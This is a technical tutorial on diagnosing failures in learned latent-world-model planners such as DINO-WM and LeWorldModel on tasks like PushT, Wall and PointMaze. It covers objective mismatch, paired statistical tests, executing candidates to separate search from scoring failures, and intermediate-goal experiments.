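# Debugging learned planners with intermediate goals, value checks and probes

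## The parts of a learned planner and where each can fail

A learned planner chooses actions by looking ahead and has at least one trained part. A typical example controls a robot arm. Its goal is a picture of the desired result, and its world model is a neural network that has learned from recordings which action leads to what. Before the arm moves, the planner runs many possible action sequences through the model and compares the predicted results. Engineers have planned with models for decades, but they usually wrote the models as equations. Learning the model from data lets the method work from camera images, but it also adds parts whose errors are hard to see.

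Researchers mostly judge learned planners by how often they reach the goal. Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* that this success rate measures the model and the search together. If a planner misses four goals in ten, the encoder may fail to track an object, the predictor may get collisions wrong, the measure of distance to the goal may be poor, or the search may be too small, and each fault needs a different fix.

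### One decision, step by step

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) sets out a planning loop that many later systems share. The loop is easiest to follow on PushT (also written Push-T), a task in which a round pusher has to slide a T-shaped block to a given position and angle, then end in its own assigned place.

The planner starts with two images, one of the current scene and one of the goal. An encoder turns each into a latent state, which is a vector of numbers. DINO-WM uses DINOv2, an image network already trained to extract general visual features, as its encoder and leaves it unchanged. LeWorldModel, a smaller system, trains its encoder and predictor together. It is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a type of model that predicts latent states without reconstructing pixels.

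The next part is the search, which usually uses the cross-entropy method (CEM). CEM draws a batch of complete action sequences from a Gaussian distribution, scores them, and keeps the best-scoring few (the "elites"). It then refits the Gaussian's mean and spread to the elites and draws again. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) gives the settings of one released PushT planner, which runs 30 rounds of 300 candidates with ten elites per round and so scores 9,000 sequences for a single plan. Each sequence has six planner actions of five simulator steps each, so a plan spans 30 simulator steps.

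To score a candidate, the planner needs its predicted outcome. The predictor $p$ takes the current latent state and the first action and returns the next latent state, which goes back in with the second action, and so on:

$$\hat z_{t+1} = p(\hat z_t, a_t), \qquad \hat z_0 = \mathrm{enc}(o_0).$$

The number of steps in this chain is the rollout horizon. The planning cost is then the squared distance between the last predicted latent state and the latent state of the goal picture:

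$$C = \lVert \hat z_T - z_g \rVert^2 .$$

Many implementations add a second term for the robot's own position. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the PushT cost as the visual distance plus 0.1 times the same distance for proprioception, the pusher's own state. Implementations also differ in which predicted steps they count. On maze tasks, *The Content-Geometry Tradeoff in World Models* (2026) sums the distance over every predicted step and doubles the weight at each one, so the last step of a five-step rollout carries just over half the total weight. On a cube-moving task, it uses only the final step. Because "latent distance" can refer to any of these costs, a diagnosis has to start from the one the planner actually minimised.

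After the last round, CEM averages its elites, and the planner executes the first part of the averaged plan. It then takes a new picture and plans again. Zhou and colleagues found that replanning along the way, rather than executing a whole plan blindly, raised success from 80% to 98% in a maze, from 74% to 96% in a two-room task and from 86% to 90% on PushT.

The rollout horizon can differ from the distance to the goal. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) uses $K$ for the number of steps the model predicts and $L$ for the number of steps to the target. With $K=5$ and $L=20$, no candidate's predicted rollout gets near the target, so the planner can only compare positions a quarter of the way along and choose the one that looks closest to the target.

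### The tasks that recur

PushT, Wall and PointMaze are the standard suite for planners of this type, according to Yin and colleagues. Wall, which Zhou and colleagues built, puts the agent in one room and the goal in another, with a single door between them. In PointMaze the planner applies forces to a ball that has to roll through a maze, so momentum matters. TwoRoom resembles Wall in that an agent must reach a goal position on a floor plan divided by a wall with a doorway.

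Meta-World is a collection of manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a door or reaching past a wall. In Cube, a task from the OGBench benchmark, an arm picks up a cube and carries it to a goal position. Sokoban is a puzzle on a small grid, where an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the level unsolvable.

### Planners built differently

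Some planners replace or extend the distance to the goal with a trained value function. TD-MPC2, by Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, has a reward to maximise instead of a goal picture. It scores a candidate by the rewards $R$ it predicts within the horizon $H$ plus an estimate $Q$ of everything after it:

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h} R(z_{t+h},a_{t+h}) + \gamma^{H} Q(z_{t+H},a_{t+H}),$$

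where the discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count less. The estimate lets a short rollout take account of distant consequences, provided it is right. For goal pictures, Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, train a value function to estimate the cost still to pay, roughly the steps left to the goal, and use that in place of the latent distance.

Two-level planners set their own intermediate goals. *SAGE* (2026) uses a pushing task to explain why this helps: the pusher may first have to move round to the correct side of the object, a position that is still far from the final goal but necessary for reaching it. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), an upper planner searches for a path to the goal over macro-actions, each a short vector that summarises a stretch of ordinary actions. A second, coarser predictor estimates the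 latent states these macro-actions would lead to. The first latent state on the chosen path becomes the target of the lower planner, which searches over ordinary actions as before, and both levels replan. On PushT with goals 75 steps away, the two-level planner succeeded in 61% of trials and the single-level planner in 17%. With goals 25 steps away, the success rates were 89% and 84%.

A third group of systems has no explicit search. MuZero, a game-playing program, runs a tree search over a learned model, and an engineer can log every branch. In contrast, the Sokoban network that Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* has neither a tree nor a separate model. They found that its activations still hold a plan of where each box will go, and that the network revises this plan before acting. Language models may do something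 similar when they write a rhyming couplet. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break in the larger models they tested, but only Gemma-3-27B used the information at that point to produce the rhyme. These systems have no list of candidates or cost function to inspect, so engineers have to diagnose them from their activations.

### What can go wrong

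Each stage of the loop has its own way of failing.

- The encoder can lose what the task depends on. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) reports a LeWorldModel whose latent state gave no usable reading of where the pusher and the object were, and whose planning cost was nearly flat across candidates. Such an encoder need not have collapsed, that is, begun to map every picture to the same point. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes encoders that keep pictures apart and still omit physical quantities the planner needs.
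- The predictor can be wrong about what an action does. On Meta-World's door task, Jia and colleagues show a plan that the model predicted would open the door; in the simulator the door stayed half open.
- The cost can rank outcomes badly even when the latent states hold the right information. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, measured latent distance in TwoRoom and found that beyond about 120 units of real distance it began to fall, so a planner could lower its cost by walking away from the goal.
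- The search can miss a good plan. In one PushT episode from Jia and colleagues, a sequence known to work had a planning cost of 0.091, while the best of the 900 recorded candidates cost 0.33. *IMWM* (2026) removes prediction error altogether by running each candidate in the real environment, and the planner with its limited search budget still failed.
- A two-level planner can choose intermediate goals that are no use to the level below. Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, added an upper level to LeWorldModel and found that CEM picked macro-actions whose final prediction lay close to the goal but whose first intermediate target was a blurred scene matching no reachable position.
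- Execution can spoil a sound choice. The average of the elites, which the planner executes, never receives a score of its own. Zhang and Li found that executing the top-scored candidate instead changed success by up to seven points, in either direction.

These failures overlap. The planning cost is the distance between a prediction and an encoded picture, so an error in either one affects how candidates are ranked. Jia and colleagues therefore use only two labels. A failure is a search failure if a known solution has a lower cost than every candidate the search tried, and a scoring failure otherwise. The half-open door counts as a scoring failure here, even though the predictor caused it.

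### Why good prediction need not give good planning

It is natural to suppose that a better predictor makes a better planner. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the standard statement of why this can fail. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded next states as likely as possible, while control picks the actions with the highest expected reward:

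$$\arg\max_\theta \sum_i \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i,a_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \arg\max_{a_{t:t+T}} \mathbb{E}\sum_i r(s_i,a_i).$$

The first problem does not include the reward $r$. A model can therefore be accurate in situations that don't affect the outcome of an episode but slightly wrong at the one moment that decides it.

They tested this on 1,000 models of cartpole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and 2,400 models of half cheetah, a simulated runner. On data from expert runs, models with higher likelihood tended to earn more reward. On data that covered the whole range of states, this trend disappeared. They then took a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for small changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The altered model earned 98, and its likelihood was slightly higher. This adversarial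 search proves that accurate models with poor control exist, but not that ordinary training finds them. The evidence on that is the scatter among the 3,400 ordinary models. In *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) classify the many remedies proposed by then.

Planners that use latent distance have a sharper form of the problem, because nothing in next-state prediction determines which latent states lie close together. Sommer and Schilling prove it in a few lines. Suppose the predictor is perfect, so that $p(E(s),a)=E(s')$ whenever action $a$ leads from state $s$ to $s'$. Now stretch the latent space with any invertible matrix $A$: use $AE$ as the encoder and $p'(z,a)=A\,p(A^{-1}z,a)$ as the predictor. Then

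$$p'(AE(s),a)=A\,p(E(s),a)=AE(s'),$$

and the new pair is just as perfect. The distances, however, have changed. If one goal lies at $(1,0)$ from the current latent state and another at $(0,2)$, the first is closer. Stretch the first axis tenfold and the second is closer, with every prediction still exact. Sommer and Schilling do not conclude that latent distance is a bad cost, only that predictive accuracy cannot settle whether it is a good one. A frozen encoder such as DINOv2 does bring a fixed geometry with it, but that geometry comes from training on images, which hold no record of how many actions separate two scenes.

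In practice, this produces what Li, Li and colleagues (2026) call a latent shortcut in *Predictive but Not Plannable*, a predicted end point that is near the goal in latent space but from which the goal can't be reached in the steps available. This can happen, for example, when the end point and the goal are on opposite sides of a wall. When they trained LeWorldModel to predict over several steps and to judge which states were reachable within a given number of steps, success on the Wall task rose from 52.8% to 83.6%. They made both changes together, so the gain can't be attributed to the improved latent geometry alone.

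Among three checkpoints in Singh's TwoRoom measurements, the one with the most accurate one-step predictions was far from the best at planning. Its prediction error was 0.116 and it reached 26% of goals a hundred steps away, while a checkpoint with an error of 0.829 reached 80%. Singh calls the relation between accuracy and planning inverse, which is too strong because the third checkpoint, with an error of 0.410, reached only 14%, and each checkpoint came from a single training run.

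Planners can fail to reach distant targets even when prediction is exact. Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned model with the Meta-World simulator and scored candidates by the true distance of the hand and the objects from their targets. With a five-step rollout, success was 92% when the target lay five steps ahead and 41% when it lay twenty steps ahead. Detours may be part of the reason, since a gripper often has to move away from the target to get into position for a grasp. But latent distance fell almost steadily along their expert demonstrations, which points more to a different cause. Once the target lay beyond the rollout, good and bad candidates received nearly the same score.

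## Measuring the failure before explaining it

Alrasheed and colleagues exposed a weakness in their planner by moving the target further away and changing nothing else. Most diagnoses can start with similar runs that change only the goal distance, the amount of search, or whether the planner replans. These runs need no access to the planner's internals. They can be compared only if they use the same episodes, and a difference between them is informative only if it is larger than chance would produce.

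### Fixing the test

Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, tested the released LeWorldModel checkpoint for TwoRoom under two protocols its developers had published. In the code repository's protocol, the goal is the image recorded 25 steps after the start, and the agent has 50 steps to reach it. The checkpoint reached 42 of 50 goals, or 84%. In the protocol from the LeWorldModel paper's appendix, the goal is 100 steps ahead and the agent has 150 steps. The same checkpoint reached 14% of these goals. The drop came from the recorded episodes, which are at most 101 frames long. The policy that recorded them stopped when it reached its target, so a goal exactly 100 steps ahead exists only in episodes where that policy ran out of time.

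An engineer should write down one list of starts and goals, the random seeds, the step budget and the success test, and use them for every run. The details of the success test affect the results. Zhang and Li check for success only at the last step, so an agent that reaches the goal and then drifts away counts as a failure. A random policy provides a baseline, and in Singh's 25-step test it succeeded in 9 of 50 runs.

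It also helps to log where each failed episode ended. One of Singh's early runs had a plausible 46% success rate and passed every automatic check. But the successes came unusually fast, and 22 of the 27 failed episodes ended farther from the goal than they had started. The agent was overshooting because Singh had given the model actions at the wrong scale.

### How large a difference has to be

If a planner's true success rate is $p$, the rate measured on $n$ independent episodes has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 40% success on 50 episodes this is

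$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4\times 0.6}{50}}\approx 0.069,$$

or about 7 points, so the usual 95% range runs from roughly 26% to 54%. The difference between two such runs on separate sets of episodes has a standard error of about 10 points. A 5-point change, which is two or three episodes, shows nothing. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, it takes about 356 independent trials per system to tell 60% from 70% reliably. Tests on real robots are often far smaller. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) works through a case with 15 successes in 18 trials against 11 in 17, and finds an 11% probability that the second policy is really the better one.

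Running the same start again with a new planner seed does not create a new episode. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) ran each of 300 start-goal pairs under three planner seeds and averaged within each pair before computing intervals. Choosing the best result among several test sets is a worse problem. *LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) discloses that its 98% on PushT came from the best of eleven draws of 50 episodes. Across all eleven, the same controller scored between 88% and 100%, with a mean of 94.5%.

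Much of this noise arises because some episodes are harder than others, and comparing two planners on the same episodes removes it. Episodes that both planners solve, or both fail, carry no information about which is better. Let $b$ be the number that only planner A solves and $c$ the number that only planner B solves. If the planners are equally good, each of these episodes is a fair coin toss. The exact McNemar test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed (capped at 1 when the split is even):

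$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\,2^{-(b+c)} .$$

*LEAF* (2026), a benchmark for robots run by AI agents, compares two control systems that solved 108 and 101 of the same 120 test cases. Only the first system solved eight of the cases, and only the second solved one, so a paired test gives $p = 2(1+9)/2^9 = 0.039$. Treating the results as unrelated samples would give about 0.18. The 0.039 is probably a little too low, because the 120 cases are three variants each of 40 tasks and so are not fully independent. A larger net gain can be weaker evidence. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), 19 improvements against eight regressions give $p = 0.052$. Because a p-value does not give the size of an effect, *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) also reports the paired difference with an interval. This difference is $(b-c)/n$,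 where $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of cases solved only by the first or only by the second system, and $n$ is the total number of cases.

Pairing can't make up for a very small test. On the same 50 episodes, Singh's retrained model solved 47 and the released model solved 42. That ten-point gain still gives $p = 0.0625$, the value for five disagreements that all go the same way, and it takes six such disagreements to get below 0.05.

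The test also accounts only for chance differences between episodes, not between training runs. In *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel twice on a large maze with identical code, data and settings. Their planner reached 87% of goals 400 steps away with one copy and 76% with the other.

### Success against distance

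Sakib and colleagues measured the released LeWorldModel's success on PushT at 89% for the usual goal distance of 25 steps, 41% at 50 steps, 21% at 75, 17% at 100 and 5% at 150. A curve like this suggests that the encoder, predictor and search are good enough for short tasks, but that something fails as the distance grows. The goal may lie beyond the rollout horizon, or the planning cost may stop distinguishing better from worse. A curve that starts low suggests a problem that affects even short tasks. On Cube, where the delicate step is gripping the cube, You and colleagues found only 48% success at 25 steps and 35% at 100.

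Recorded steps are a rough measure of distance, since a demonstrator can spend 50 steps going almost nowhere. In TwoRoom, You and colleagues saw success fall from 91% to 27% as the goal moved from 25 to 75 steps ahead. When they regrouped the same episodes by the physical distance between start and goal, success fell from 99.8% in the nearest fifth to 7.6% in the farthest. The step budget can also distort the curve. Both studies allow twice as many steps as the recording took, so the planner gets more time to reach distant goals. On the large maze, the success rate of Sakib and colleagues' planner rose with distance, from 62% at 50 steps to 87% at 400.

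Similar curves can have different causes. LeWorldModel also fails on distant goals in a medium-sized PointMaze, where its success rate drops from 50% at 50 steps to 13% at 200. Sakib and colleagues trace this to a latent distance that stops guiding the planner towards the goal once the goal is a few moves away. On PushT, they attribute most of the failure to a latent distance that gives the pusher more weight than the block.

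### One plan or several

The next comparison is between replanning during an episode and executing one whole plan without new observations. Zhang and Li did this with JEPA-WM, a released planner of the same type as DINO-WM. With its normal search settings, it solved 77.1% of PointMaze episodes with one plan and 91.0% with replanning. A gain like this suggests that some plans fail because of errors a new observation can correct, such as prediction errors that build up along the rollout.

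But a planner that replans six times also searches six times. Zhang and Li separated the effect of new observations from that of extra search on PushT. With a small search of five rounds of 64 candidates, one plan solved 12.5% of episodes and replanning solved 36.1%. They then gave the single plan six times as many candidates per round, so that both versions scored 1,920 sequences per episode. The single plan solved 70 of 144 episodes and replanning solved 52, so the new observations brought no visible benefit. Only the single plan solved 27 of the episodes, and only replanning solved another nine ($p = 0.0039$). On PointMaze, however, replanning with 1,920 sequences solved 89.6% of episodes, more than one plan chosen from 9,000, so extra search can't explain the gain there.

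Replanning can also lower success rates. Bansal and colleagues ran CEM on PushT and got 34% success when it replanned after every block of five actions, but 90% when it replanned only after carrying out all five blocks of its plan. One possible cause they describe is that, if the cost counts only the end of the plan, each new plan moves the deadline back, and the agent keeps approaching the goal without arriving. They demonstrate this effect in a controller they trained, not in CEM, so it is unclear how much of CEM's drop it explains.

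### More search

If success rises with the number of candidates, the search was too small, and the score was good enough to pick out better candidates from the extra ones. Zhang and Li raised single-plan success on PushT from 12.5% to 67.4% by going from the small search to the released setting of 30 rounds of 300 candidates. On harder goals, adding candidates can make little difference. You et al. gave LeWorldModel four times its default number of candidates at the longest distance in each of four tasks, and success rose by at most 3.2 percentage points.

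It is best to change one setting at a time. When Sakib and colleagues raised the number of candidates from 300 to 1,000 in TwoRoom, success went from 58% to 56%. Doubling the rollout horizon instead raised it to 76%. If success stays flat as the number of candidates grows, the search may be missing a good plan that no practical number of samples would find, or the planning cost may rank that plan too low. Scoring a known solution tells these apart.

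### Executing the candidates

None of these runs examine what happens inside the planner. Zhang and Li did so by executing the planner's candidates. They used JEPA-WM and DINO-WM, which share an encoder but have different predictors, on PointMaze, PushT, Wall and a Meta-World task in which the arm reaches past a wall. Each task had 144 episodes, 48 for each of three seeds, and both models had the same starts and goals.

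At the first decision of each episode, they collected four sets of 64 candidate action sequences: those from the last CEM round, those from the first CEM round, those recorded from similar starting states, and hand-built ones, such as one action held throughout. They ran every candidate in the simulator from the episode's exact starting state. A candidate's true cost $J$ is the distance used in the task's success test, divided by the threshold for success, so a candidate succeeds exactly when $J<1$. In PointMaze, the ball has to stop within 0.5 of the goal, so stopping 0.4 away gives a true cost of 0.8.

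*Coverage* is the share of episodes in which at least one candidate succeeds. *Normalised regret* measures how well the planning cost chooses among whatever candidates there are. For episode $i$, let $J_i(\hat c_i)$ be the true cost of the top-ranked candidate, $J_i^*$ the lowest true cost in the set and $\bar J_i$ the average. Then

$$\mathrm{NR}=\frac{\sum_i \big(J_i(\hat c_i)-J_i^*\big)}{\sum_i \big(\bar J_i-J_i^*\big)} .$$

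Normalised regret is 0 if the planner always chooses the best candidate and averages 1 if it chooses at random. Suppose four candidates have true costs of 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 2.0, and the planner chooses the second. Its regret is 0.4 and the average regret of a random choice is 0.8, so its normalised regret is 0.5. The chosen candidate still succeeds, which is why Zhang and Li also count successes.

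The table gives their results for JEPA-WM as percentages of episodes. The last three columns describe the final CEM round of a single plan.

| Task | Search | Replanning | One plan | Coverage | Top-ranked succeeds | Random one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | small | 89.6 | 61.8 | 90.3 | 56.2 | 34.0 |
| PointMaze | released | 91.0 | 77.1 | 91.7 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| PushT | small | 36.1 | 12.5 | 26.4 | 18.1 | 1.8 |
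| PushT | released | 68.1 | 67.4 | 68.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Wall | small | 54.9 | 27.1 | 36.1 | 29.9 | 3.9 |
| Wall | released | 87.5 | 73.6 | 84.0 | 74.3 | 71.7 |

With the small search on PointMaze, 90.3% of episodes had a successful candidate, but the top-ranked candidate succeeded in only 56.2%, so ranking was the bottleneck. On PushT and Wall, the bottleneck was coverage. Few episodes had a successful candidate, and the planner ranked one first in most of those that did.

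After the released search, the top-ranked candidate did no better than a random one. This doesn't show that the score is useless, because thirty rounds of selection by the same score had already moved the whole sample to a region where, on PointMaze, three in four candidates succeed. But the score no longer helped to choose among the remaining candidates, even when their outcomes differed. In the 82 PointMaze episodes where some candidates succeeded and others failed, the top-ranked candidate succeeded 72% of the time and a random one 74%.

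The usual success rate does not show any of this. With replanning, PointMaze success was about 90% at both search sizes, even though selecting plans by score in the small search missed more than a third of the available successes. Replanning and wide search can hide a poor ranking, and the weakness may appear only when the planner has less computing time or cannot replan. Zhang and Li recommend reporting single-plan success and a direct measure of ranking alongside the usual success rate.

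Two controls help to locate the fault. The first scores the picture that each candidate really produced, which takes the predictor out of the comparison. For JEPA-WM's last CEM round this cut normalised regret on PointMaze from 0.61 to 0.06, so there the predictor was at fault. On PushT it fell only from 0.58 to 0.53, so even perfect predictions would hardly have improved the choice. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) turns this idea into a sum. It executes 128 candidates from the final CEM population and records the task error $q$ of each. If $j$ is the candidate the planner chose, $k^*$ the one whose real outcome lies closest to the goal in latent space, and $m$ the one with the smallest task error, then

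$$q_j-q_m=(q_j-q_{k^*})+(q_{k^*}-q_m).$$

The first bracket is the share due to the predictor, and the second is the share due to the latent distance. The predictor's share can be negative, because a wrong prediction sometimes happens to favour a better candidate.

Zhang and Li's second control scores the real outcomes against the previous episode's goal. If the ranking depends on the goal, regret should rise to about 1 or more. In the last CEM round on PointMaze, PushT and Wall, it rose to between 1.01 and 1.33. But for JEPA-WM on the hand-built PushT sequences, regret was 0.36 with the right goal and 0.38 with the wrong one, so low regret on those sequences is not evidence that the score depends on the goal.

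On Meta-World, the ranking was not clearly better than chance on the last CEM round, where normalised regret was 0.94 (95% interval 0.87 to 1.02). It was far worse than chance on recorded sequences, where regret was 1.99. A successful recorded sequence was available in 26% of episodes, but the planner never ranked one first. Scoring real outcomes reduced the two regrets only to 0.83 and 1.75. This part of the study covers one model with the small search, and none of the planner's own candidates reached the goal within 30 steps.

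The result can depend on which candidates are ranked and how true cost is measured. In a separate test on PushT, Zhang and Li used scripted pushes as candidates and took the true cost from the environment's reward. The top-ranked candidate was the best one in 2.4% of cases, against 5.8% for a random ranking. The candidates from a planner's own last round are the most relevant for diagnosing it, because it has to choose among them. The method needs a simulator that can return to an exact state, so it can't run on a real robot. Zhang and Li applied it only to the first decision of each episode.

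Ranking a fixed set of candidates more accurately may not improve the planner. Zhang and Li trained a new scorer for PointMaze that cut the regret on stored candidates from 2.64 to 1.33. When they used it to choose among the planner's final candidates, the planner solved 28 of 48 episodes, compared with 33 for the original planner.

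## Giving the planner intermediate goals known to be reachable

A planner that fails on a distant goal may still be able to reach it through a series of closer goals. Success rates and candidate rankings can show the failure, but not whether closer goals would help. An engineer can test this by taking states from a successful run and giving them to the planner one at a time as targets. The encoder, predictor, planning cost and search stay the same, so any change in success comes from the targets.

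### The procedure

The intermediate goals should come from a run known to solve the episode under test, with the same start, object positions and goal. Alrasheed and colleagues ran a scripted expert from the same reset of the environment. In a run from a different reset, the drawer or door may be in another place, and the planner may be unable to reach the state shown in the goal image.

A good first spacing for the intermediate goals is the rollout horizon or slightly less, because some candidates can then reach the target in prediction. Wider spacings are useful later as a control.

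The simplest method is to give the planner its intermediate goals one at a time, in order. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), a benchmark of household robot tasks, tracks progress this way. It checks the simulator's state to see whether the current goal has been met, such as whether an object is in its container. Once the goal is met, it records the step and moves on to the next one. Alrasheed and colleagues used a moving target instead. At every control step, their planner finds the demonstration state most similar to the current latent state and aims for the state five steps later. This method doesn't need to test whether a goal has been reached, but it leaves no record of where the planner got stuck, and a wrong match can skip part of the route.

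With a queue, the arrival test should use simulator positions where possible, since latent distance may itself be the fault. The test also shouldn't be too strict. In PointMaze, the recorded ball passes through most states at speed, so requiring the planner's ball to stop at each one would make the task harder. Sakib and colleagues found that a planner can do well without fully reaching its intermediate targets. In a medium-sized maze, these targets typically started 4.4 moves away, with a move being roughly the distance covered in five simulator steps. The ball usually got no closer to them than about two moves, yet it reached 85% of the final goals.

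Each target needs a time limit, so that a stuck run ends at a known place. The total number of steps must match the budget for the run given only the final goal. The planner also has to replan often enough for the spacing between targets. When Sakib and colleagues set targets two moves ahead but executed five blocks of actions before replanning, success in the same maze was 57%. Planning and executing only two blocks at a time raised it to 92% on one set of 50 episodes.

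Finally, the engineer runs both conditions on the same episodes and compares them with the paired test. If the search settings change along with the targets, the engineer needs to run all four combinations of old and new settings and targets. Sakib and colleagues also lengthened the rollout and scored each candidate by its closest approach to the target, so they tested the new search settings and the new targets separately. The table gives success rates in percent.

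| Target | Search | PointMaze, 200 steps | TwoRoom, 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| final goal | original | 12 | 32 |
| final goal | changed | 9 | 61 |
| nearby | original | 85 | 66 |
| nearby | changed | 87 | 94 |

In the maze, almost the whole gain came from the targets. In TwoRoom, both changes helped.

### Reading a rise, no rise or a fall

If success rises clearly, the encoder, predictor and search are good enough for each short stretch, and the planner was failing to find the right direction over the longer distance. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) proves that a planner aiming straight at the final goal can get stuck even if it makes no prediction errors and always finds the best short plan. For example, if the way around a wall first leads away from the goal, every position within the rollout may be farther from the goal than the current one, so the best short plan is to stay put.

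If success stays low, something is failing between one intermediate goal and the next. Sakib and colleagues gave nearby targets to PLDM, another latent world model. Its success rose from 50% to 97% in TwoRoom but only from 3% to 4% in the medium maze, where PLDM could not reliably reach targets even six moves away. Alrasheed and colleagues saw the same limit on unfamiliar tasks. With expert targets five steps ahead, their planner succeeded in 82% of episodes on its training tasks and in 10% on four tasks with new objects or motions. Spacing that is too wide, an arrival test that is too strict or a time limit that is too short can also keep success low, so these are worth checking before blaming the predictor.

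If intermediate goals raise the success rate only slightly, one kind of stretch between them is usually still too hard. On Cube, nearby goals raised LeWorldModel's success rate only from 19% to 26%, and in 15 of 40 failed runs the arm never touched the cube.

Intermediate targets can also lower success when the goal is already within the planner's range. On PushT goals 25 steps away, the changed search succeeded 91% of the time when it aimed straight at the goal and 82% of the time with intermediate targets. Sakib and colleagues traced a similar drop on a simple arm-reaching task to small detours through the targets.

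### How far ahead a planner can rank actions

Alrasheed and colleagues wanted to know how close a target has to be before a world model can tell good actions from bad ones. They trained predictors on top of five frozen image or video encoders and tested them on Meta-World. At several points in each expert demonstration, they took the expert's next five control steps and 100 random action sequences of the same length. (One control step is two simulator actions.) The target was the expert's own state $L$ steps later. Each sequence $\mathbf a$ received a score for the closest its predicted path came to that target:

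$$J_L(\mathbf a)=\min_{1\le k\le K}\Big[1-\cos\big(\hat z_{t+k}(\mathbf a),\,z_{t+L}\big)\Big],\qquad K=5.$$

The *expert percentile* is the percentage of random sequences that score better (lower) than the expert's sequence. For example, if seven of the 100 random sequences score better, the percentile is 7. An uninformative score would give 50. The *plannable range* is the largest tested $L$ at which the percentile, averaged over tasks, is 10 or less.

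On four tasks with doors and drawers, the plannable range was ten steps for two encoders, V-JEPA 2.1 and DINOv2, and five for the other three. Expert demonstrations on the sixteen main tasks take 16 to 53 steps. None of the encoders passed the test with the final picture as the target. In recordings of a real robot arm, the trained predictors had ranges of zero to five recorded steps, though the robot and its time step were different.

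Making the predictor 81 times larger, from 3.75 million to 305 million parameters, improved its predictions but left the range at ten steps. Training on five-step instead of one-step predictions increased the range for V-JEPA 2.1 from five steps to ten, but training on twenty-step predictions did not extend it further. A longer rollout at planning time did extend the range. The table gives the expert percentile for one V-JEPA 2.1 predictor.

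| Rollout horizon | Target 5 steps ahead | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.5 | 5.2 | 32.9 |
| 10 steps | 0.5 | 0.0 | 15.7 |
| 20 steps | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The same predictor ranked actions poorly for a target twenty steps away when its rollout was too short to reach the target, and perfectly once the rollout could reach it. On the drawer-closing task, the percentile for that target fell from 75, which is worse than chance, to zero.

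Random sequences are easy to beat, however. When Alrasheed and colleagues replaced them with slightly altered copies of the expert's actions, the percentile at a twenty-step rollout rose from zero to 13 for V-JEPA 2.1 and from 0.3 to 35 for VideoPrism, the weakest encoder on this test. Late in a planner's search, its candidates become similar to one another, more like the altered copies than random sequences. Zhang and Li found the ranking weakest at that stage on PointMaze and PushT. The plannable range therefore probably overstates how far ahead the planner can plan, but it was still useful for predicting success. On eight further tasks, Alrasheed's team predicted at least 95% success where the range was above zero and at most 30% where it was zero, and seven of the eight predictions were right.

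The test with real control used V-JEPA 2.1, a five-step rollout and twenty episodes on each of the sixteen tasks. Given a picture of the completed task, the planner succeeded in 30% of episodes. Given expert targets five steps ahead, it succeeded in 76%, completing 146 more episodes while still completing every one it had completed with the picture. Both versions observed and replanned at every control step and had 100 steps to finish.

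Prediction errors seem to matter less for distant targets than for near ones. With targets twenty steps ahead, the learned model reached 40%, compared with 41% when the real simulator made the predictions. With targets five steps ahead, the learned model reached 76% and the simulator 92%, and prediction errors may explain part of that gap. The comparison isn't exact, because the simulator version scored candidates by true distance and the learned version by latent distance.

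### Finding out why success rose

The rise from 30% to 76% has several possible explanations. Expert targets bring the goal within the length of the rollout, but they also reveal the route and keep the agent near states that resemble the training data.

To isolate the effect of distance, the engineer can keep the same targets and lengthen the rollout. Alrasheed and colleagues did this on eight tasks with expert targets twenty steps ahead. A five-step rollout succeeded in 17% of episodes and a twenty-step rollout in 37%. When they cut the number of candidates so that both used the same computation, the longer rollout still succeeded in 29%. It succeeded in 26 episodes where the shorter one failed, and failed in six where the shorter one succeeded. Both versions received the same hints about the route, so the hints can't explain the difference.

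Another way to test the same idea is to space the intermediate goals farther apart. Sakib and colleagues varied both settings in the medium maze, with goals 200 steps away. The table gives success in percent over 100 episodes. Each block is five simulator steps.

| Rollout horizon | Target 2 moves ahead | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 blocks | 66 | 92 | 88 | 60 | 11 |
| 10 blocks | 57 | 77 | 89 | 75 | 35 |
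| 15 blocks | 45 | 82 | 87 | 71 | 65 |

With the shortest rollout, targets twelve moves ahead were no better than the final goal alone. Tripling the rollout length raised success to 65%, still well below the rate with closer targets. This is partly because latent distance becomes unreliable after a few moves in this maze. Wider spacing also reveals less of the route, so varying the spacing alone can't separate the two effects.

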